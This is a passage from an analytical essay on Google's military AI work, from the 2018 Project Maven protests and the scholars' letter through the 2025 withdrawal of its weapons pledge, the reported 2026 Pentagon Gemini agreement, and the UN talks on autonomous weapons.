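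A second organiser, Amr Gaber, gave a similar account under his own name at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that August. Gaber was a Google engineer who helped write the employees' letter. In *Transcript of UN remarks by Amr Gaber at CCW 2018/28/8*, Gaber (2018) said that more than 4,000 colleagues had signed it but that this "alone was not enough". He credited a combination of workers, academics, students and outside groups, including ICRAC.

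Both men or women of the campaign had some reason to be generous.

Kim hoped to build lasting ties with groups such as ICRAC. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Gaber also thanked, published Kim's remarks. But Kim and Gaber were also trying to convince tech workers of their own power, and sharing the credit with professors did not obviously help that cause. Their agreement that outside support mattered therefore deserves some weight. It is weaker evidence of what executives were thinking, since neither Kim nor Gaber took part in the decision.

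The claim about Li is plausible. She was on sabbatical from Stanford from January 2017 to September 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, so she would soon return to working with academics. Four of the first 100 signatories were current or retired members of her own department, computer science. Google's other AI leaders were exposed in a similar way. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted that Jeff Dean, Peter Norvig and Demis Hassabis had all signed a 2015 open letter calling for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which is what the scholars were asking Google to support.

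But Li had been nervous about Maven long before any scholar wrote to her. Business Insider reported that in September 2017 she warned a colleague in defence sales to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when publicising the contract, because the press would use it to damage Google. After that email leaked, she told The New York Times that working on any project she thought would weaponise AI was deeply against her principles. The leak alone would have given her reason enough to say this. Her email shows that Google worried about its image from the beginning. A protest by famous AI researchers was bad for that image, and Google also hired from their departments.

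Pichai came closer than any other executive to confirming this, at an event held by Wired magazine in October 2018. An interviewer asked him whether employees had influenced Google's withdrawal from JEDI. According to Business Insider's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018), he replied that Google is not run "by holding referendums", and that the decision was also about "the debate within the AI community". Meyer (2018), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service*, took the answer to cover Maven as well.

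Bengio and his fellow signatories were part of that community, but so were Google's own researchers. Greene wrote in June that the company had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on its new principles. In *Google’s Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries* (Kowitt, 2018), she said that they cared deeply about how people would use their technology. Pichai may have had Google's researchers in mind. He also had a motive to play down the staff revolt, since admitting that it had worked would have encouraged another one. His remark suggests that expert opinion had some influence at Google, but he did not mention the scholars' letter.

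The letter probably helped, but Google would probably have let the contract lapse without it. The employees had already won a conditional promise in April, and they could hurt the company by quitting or leaking, which the scholars could not. The scholars made it harder for executives to dismiss the objections as the worries of a naive minority, which may have brought the decision forward or made it firmer.

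### KAIST, Microsoft and Amazon

Scholars had recently won a similar dispute without a staff revolt. In April 2018 academic researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute described the boycott as successful. KAIST was a much easier target than Google because a university relies on academics elsewhere as partners and visitors. The scholars who wrote to Google made no threats, such as turning down its research money or no longer sending it their students, and Google had a possible $10 billion contract at stake. The KAIST case shows that academics can sometimes force a change by themselves, but it is not much evidence that a letter without a threat could have done the same at Google.

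The scholars' letter noted that Microsoft and Amazon already had similar military contracts, but Asaro said in Stanford CIS's *The Line Between Big Tech and Defense Work* that there were no plans to write to either company, "as there has not been a similar effort by employees in other companies". He evidently saw the letter as a way to support employees who were already protesting.

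## What became of the letter's three demands

### Ending the Maven contract

Google left Project Maven, but later than the scholars had asked. It let the contract run out instead of terminating it, and Castelino reported that work would continue until the contract expired in 2019. Google announced the decision on 1 June 2018, about halfway through the contract's term.

Other companies then took over the work, mainly Palantir with its Maven Smart System. Landes reports in *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* that by the time of the Iran war, this system also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

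### The AI Principles of June 2018

The scholars also wanted Google to promise not to develop military technologies, and not to let armed forces use the personal data it had collected. Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, in a blog post by Pichai. Most of them are general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The part closest to the scholars' demand is a list of four kinds of AI that the company said it would not design or deploy:

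1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
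4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The ban on weapons gave the scholars part of what they wanted. But weapons are only one kind of military technology, and Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Casilli, one of the letter's first signatories, pointed this out on his blog.

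It is unclear whether the Principles would have ruled out Maven. Google had always maintained that the project was "non-offensive", and anyone who believed that could argue that labelling objects in a video does not directly facilitate injury. The item on surveillance seems to fit better, since Maven's purpose was to analyse surveillance footage, but it depends on what the accepted norms are. Asaro objected to this qualification at once, saying in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance "are all contested and debated". If governments disagree about what is acceptable, a company can choose the reading that suits it. Asaro thought that Google should have rejected Maven under this rule, but he conceded that this depended on how one interpreted it.

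The scholars got no specific commitment on personal data. Pichai promised privacy safeguards, an opportunity for notice and consent, and "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". He did not mention military use of that data, and neither did the executives who announced the revised Principles in 2025.

### How Google dropped the weapons pledge

The Principles seem to have lost Google business for a while. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner attributes Google's withdrawal from the JEDI competition in October 2018 to the Principles. Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, until he resigned over the company's military work.

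This restraint did not last. In 2021, with the weapons pledge still in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google says the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", but it is hard to see how it could guarantee this if it cannot turn any agency away. That November, Wired said in a headline that Google was cozying up to the Pentagon, and Senator Markey's office later cited the article in a letter to Google.

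On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of things it would not pursue. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among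 other things, "supports national security".

These are reasons for Google to do more work with the American military, but they are weaker reasons for giving up the ban on weapons, since a company can help a democracy with cybersecurity or logistics and still refuse to build weapons. They also contradict the scholars' view that a company with users all over the world should not take one country's side.

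Google was reluctant to draw attention to the change. Fortune (2025) noted that the blog post did not mention the old promises, and that a spokesperson asked about them referred reporters to the post. Markey complained that the post came no closer to those promises than a vague commitment to pursue AI "responsibly". No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask Off*, a call to action for Google workers, described the 2018 limits as concessions that the Maven protest had won and executives had now withdrawn.

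Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner replies that a principle is meant to settle the matter beforehand, so that nobody can argue around it when a tempting project comes along. The 2018 text supports Turner, because it allowed benefits to be weighed against risks for harmful technologies in general but made no such exception to the ban on weapons.

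### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company amended an existing contract to allow this. The Pentagon's own software can send requests to Google's models through an API. Three million Pentagon personnel could already use Gemini on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web.

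The rest of the wording comes from a press report that Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not verify. Under the reported terms, both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of their targets, unless people properly oversee and control it. But the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

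Lawyers and other experts doubt that these limits bind the Pentagon. Saying that a system "should not" be used for something expresses a shared expectation, and the Pentagon would not clearly breach the contract by using it that way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract at least seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Google's contract has no such guarantee. Bullock added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. He was cautious about the comparison because OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and other terms might undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

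A lot therefore depends on what is lawful. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities may buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. The scholars had feared that Google would hand its users' data to the military. With a capable enough model, the military might not need that data, because it could buy other companies' data and analyse it with Google's software.

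Google publicly defended its position as normal and responsible. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google also told Axios, for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

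The company may well mean this. But it has no veto and probably knows little about what the military does with Gemini on a classified network, so it has few ways to act on its opposition. In the company's favour, a DeepMind researcher critical of the deal told Nolan anonymously that models like Gemini are still too large and too slow to run on something like a drone. He worried that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems.

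### Why protest failed in 2026

AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter of objection to Pichai. It became public on 27 April, the same day Google signed the deal. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", the employees wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), and they added that the systems make mistakes. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with nearly 5,000 for the employees' letter of 2018.

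Earlier, in February, Turner had organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any such deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a separate earlier letter, signed by nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff, that called for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Protesters had less power in 2026 than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. The mailing lists and internal social network where the Maven campaign had grown were gone. Google never told staff that it was negotiating, and the anonymous researcher said that some did not know about the letter. The Maven protesters had months to build support before Google had to decide on a renewal,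 whereas in 2026 many employees would have learned of the contract only after Google had signed it.

Refusing had also become much riskier for Google. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, filed a brief in its support. But OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted terms similar to Google's. Google had given up a small contract and the hope of larger ones in 2018, but by refusing in 2026 it would have risked the same punishment as Anthropic while its rivals took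 the work. Even a protest as large as the one over Maven might have failed under those conditions.

The Maven protest still had some effect on the negotiations. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the earlier contract and might back out again. The brief that Dean signed added to their doubts. These doubts may have slowed the deal but did not stop it.

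Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, because he thought Google could ignore a hundred departing engineers but not its chief scientist. He also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, which would have let the military use Google's AI for many purposes while requiring human control over each attack. He sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to policy staff, and Turner says they never gave him an assessment. The Pentagon might well have rejected such terms, as it had rejected Anthropic's, but Google does not seem to have proposed them.

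Some people quit, as they had in 2018. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the announcement and resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she urged colleagues in her farewell letter to "stay human". Breese credits her with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff, but the contract remains in place.

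### What scholars did in 2026

No group of scholars seems to have organised a comparable letter in support of Google's staff in 2026. At a conference in Paris in February, Turner sought something similar, asking Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent AI researcher to sign the scholars' letter, for a statement backing Anthropic and opposing unregulated autonomous weapons. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, said from the stage that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would probably poll its members on taking a position. Turner says neither the poll nor a statement ever appeared. He has a grievance, and much of this happened in private, although he recorded Russell's remarks.

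The closest equivalent is a joint statement of 16 June 2026, which Amnesty International wrote with the digital rights group Access Now. Amnesty's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) gives the full text. The scholars had worried about what would happen if commanders removed human review. The statement's signatories go further. They say that human review can already be a "rubber stamp", and they want companies to stop supplying AI for choosing targets even if a person approves each one.

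Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* lists 137 organisations and 165 individuals as signatories. ICRAC, Suchman, Irani and Asaro are not among them, though Elke Schwarz signed as an individual with ICRAC as her affiliation. The missing names may mean very little, since Lemkin Institute records that Asaro, by then ICRAC's chair, was still speaking publicly about AI targeting in connection with the strike on a school in Iran. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Tech Workers Coalition both signed, as did more than 50 people who gave Google or DeepMind as their employer, about a third of the individuals. Unlike the 2018 letter, which academics signed in support of Google's employees, this statement was written by outside campaigners and signed by some of the employees themselves.

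### Supporting a ban on autonomous weapons

The scholars' remaining demand was that Google take no part in autonomous weapons and support efforts to ban them. The weapons pledge in the AI Principles covered the first part until 2025, at least for AI that Google itself designed or deployed. Castelino reported in 2018 that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was urging Google to support a ban by publicly endorsing a treaty, but there is no sign that the company ever did.

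DeepMind came much closer in 2018, when it signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, as did Hassabis and Dean. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, which is almost word for word what the scholars had asked of Google. They also called on governments to pass laws against them. But DeepMind was only one part of Google, which did not sign. Turner argues that nobody who made that promise could consistently stay at Google after the April 2026 deal. That seems a little strong, as the deal does not commit Google to building autonomous weapons, but it is difficult to promise not to support such weapons while supplying a customer you have no power to refuse.

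Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been successful. Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, found records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, but Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". The project was very close to what the scholars feared, but Google's stated reason does not commit it to refusing similar work in the future.

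Governments have moved further towards the scholars' position than Google has, but they have not agreed on a ban. According to Castelino, 26 countries wanted a ban in April 2018, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. Stop Killer Robots says it was the fourth such resolution in four years. These votes show broad concern but create no binding rules, and a state can support a resolution without wanting a ban.

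The members of the CCW met in Geneva the following month. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States left open whether the accord would be legally binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

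The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a treaty. In November, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Some observers and former military officials now think willing states should consider negotiating elsewhere. Those states could then finish a treaty without Russia or the United States, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
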